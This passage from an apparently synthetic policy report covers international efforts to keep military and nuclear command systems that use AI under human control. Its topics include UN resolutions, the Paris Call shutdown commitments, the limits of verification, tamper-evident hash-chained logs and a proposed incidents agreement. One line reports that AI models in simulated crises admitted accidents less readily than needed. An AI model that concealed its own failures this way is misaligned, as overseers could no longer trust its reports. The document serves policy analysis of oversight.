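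The UN General Assembly first took up the issue on 1 December 2025. Its resolution demands "human control and oversight" of whole NC3 systems, including those that use AI, which is broader than the Biden-Xi statement (the text is reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026)). According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted in favour, nine voted against and 44 abstained. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

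A government can vote against the resolution and still oppose letting machines launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had all promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions on nuclear use. Washington objected that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Assembly resolutions of this sort are not legally binding.

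The latest appeal came on 4 December 2026, when the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons used a UN conference to call on nuclear-armed states to keep these weapons under human control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so no government that runs an NC3 system took part.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closer to the design limits above. It says that states should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, reports that 60 countries have endorsed it. China and Russia have not, and the declaration is not binding. An early version also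 called for human control over nuclear use, but the final text left this out.

UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating a set of rules, and the UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

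These talks take place under a weapons convention with 128 members that decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The General Assembly needs only a majority, and in December 2025 it passed a resolution on the same subject by 164 votes to six. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered the air base battery, because an officer approved the shot. The UN is starting a separate initiative on military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

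The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, covers AI in general (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers promise to have ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. The signatories also support rapid alerts and information sharing about serious incidents in which people lose control of an AI system.

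Lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch list has nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), which relays a Canadian statement, lists six. It also says that others can still join, which may explain the difference. The United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither list.

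The Paris Call does not mention armed forces' own use of AI, and a developer may not be able to control a model that runs on a military's secret network. The French group CeSIA has criticised the call more generally as too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

### Why human control is hard to verify

Nuclear inspectors could often settle a dispute by taking a measurement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* to argue that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers can partly reconstruct how a model works internally, but not well enough to produce evidence that experts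 everywhere would accept.

A state can also change its software after the inspectors leave. Suppose 5 of a country's 100 batteries break an agreed rule, and inspectors examine 20 at random. They have a 68% chance of finding at least one violation if the violations are still there when they arrive. That is a fair assumption for a missile in a silo, but a crew can replace a program in minutes, so the chance of catching illegal software could be close to zero.

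The same hardware can run with or without a person. A Patriot battery in automatic mode looks the same from outside as one whose crew must approve each launch. Even an observer who watched the officer press the button could not tell whether the officer had time to judge whether to launch.

Openness is also dangerous, because a state might have to reveal code, thresholds and training data to prove what its software does. An enemy who knew the port battery's threshold could trip its breaker, and an enemy with a copy of the model could search for inputs that fool it.

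Some evidence would be easier to share:

| What outsiders could check | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Who must approve an action | Whether crews follow the rules in war |
| Observed exercises | Whether a crew can stop the system and work in its fallback state | Whether the crew rehearsed for the visitors, or will use different software in war |
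| Hardware | Whether a launch needs a physical key, or whether a cable joins two networks | Whether the person with the key has good information |
| Sealed logs | When a person approved an action, and how long they took | Whether the person thought about it, or another system acted without a log |

Sealed logs are the most promising item in the table, because they can show that a record is unchanged without revealing it in advance. The system gives each new record a short code, calculated from the record and the code before it:

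$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{record}_i)$$

*H* is a hash function, a calculation whose result changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the input. Each day the state gives its rival only the latest code, which reveals nothing about the records. After an accident, the state can show its rival that day's log, and the rival can recalculate the codes to check that nobody has edited it. The log of the imagined headquarters that approved 40 targets an hour would have shown how little time the officer spent on each.

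A sealed log can still contain a false entry if the system recorded the event incorrectly. Outsiders also have no good way to check how a model would behave in an unprecedented crisis, and the state that owns the model may not know either.

Nuclear arms control is in poor shape as well. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

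Verification matters less when a rule covers behaviour the other side can see. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The agreement would create a forum where states share information about military systems that use machine learning, to reduce the risk that an accident escalates. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

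American and Soviet crews harassed one another in the years before 1972, and some of their ships collided. The 1972 agreement required captains to keep a safe distance and signal what they were doing, and it barred them from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. It did not limit how many ships or weapons either side could have. It needed no inspectors, because each captain could see what the other was doing. The two navies also met every year to discuss incidents.

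A version for autonomous systems would work best if it covered all uncrewed craft, because a captain can see that a boat has no crew but not whether AI is steering it. It could set minimum distances, cap the power of jammers and create a radio signal that means "this craft is malfunctioning". The signal could prevent some of the kind of confusion over accidents seen in Payne's simulated crises, but only if states admitted accidents more readily than Payne's models did.

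In the strait, the jamming grew every second, so a phone call would have come too late. Both sides' software would have to recognise the signal and pause on its own. This may be as close as states can get to the battlefield circuit breaker that the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggested creating by treaty. Because an enemy could fake a malfunction to gain time, the pause should be short and apply to jamming, not to missile defence.

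A state could also attack on purpose and call it an accident. Handing over a sealed log would make an honest explanation more believable, and refusing would look suspicious. The agreement would do little about cyber operations or NC3, because states hide both.

This is still only a proposal, and a modest one. Confidence-building measures like it aim for openness and cooperation, whereas arms control sets limits. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting also doubted that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would suit AI. Private companies lead AI development, and the risks are more uncertain and more widely spread than those of nuclear weapons.

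### Whether unverifiable limits favour cheats

Critics object that a limit nobody can verify gives an advantage to whoever breaks it. Suppose a state gains *G* from a limit if its rival also keeps it, and loses *K* if the rival secretly cheats. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, the limit is worth keeping when

$$p > \frac{K}{G + K}$$

Suppose both states in the strait agree to wait ten minutes before increasing their jamming. Each values avoiding a crisis at 5 points, and losing radio contact with its boats because the other side cheated at minus 4. The agreement is then worth keeping only if the chance that the other side complies is above 44%. A suspicious government with no means of checking might put that chance at 20% and refuse. For limits like this one, the critics are right, and better verification would help by raising the chance of compliance.

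For other limits, *K* is negative, meaning that the state gains even if its rival cheats, so it can benefit without a treaty or any trust in its rival. A battery that can distinguish a missing list of flight plans from an empty one protects its owner's aircraft whatever the enemy does. Keeping test data away from live warning screens and using independent sensors to confirm a nuclear attack also benefit a state regardless of its rival's actions.

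*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues more broadly that militaries and leaders both have reasons to avoid handing over too much to machines, because militaries want their systems to work and leaders want to control any use of nuclear weapons themselves. But it predicts that this caution will be weaker in states that doubt their nuclear weapons would survive a first strike.

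The Soviet Perimeter system is an example of what such doubts can lead to. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Accounts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Su and colleagues add that fear of falling behind could push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces. A government that wants its rival to keep people in charge therefore has a reason not to threaten the rival's submarines and mobile missiles.

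States also act against their own interests when they are in a hurry. American commanders had good reason to heed the warnings about old data before the Minab strike, but reportedly bypassed them. A rule that a commander cannot waive alone would protect against such haste, and a public promise to other countries could make the rule harder to drop when a war starts.

Even when a limit is in a state's own interest, an agreement can be useful because rivals may not know that the limit exists. If American leaders wrongly believed that China had automated its launch decisions, they might shorten their own decision time. A promise alone would do little to reassure them. Regular exercises with foreign observers could do more, although the observers could never be sure what software would be running in a war.
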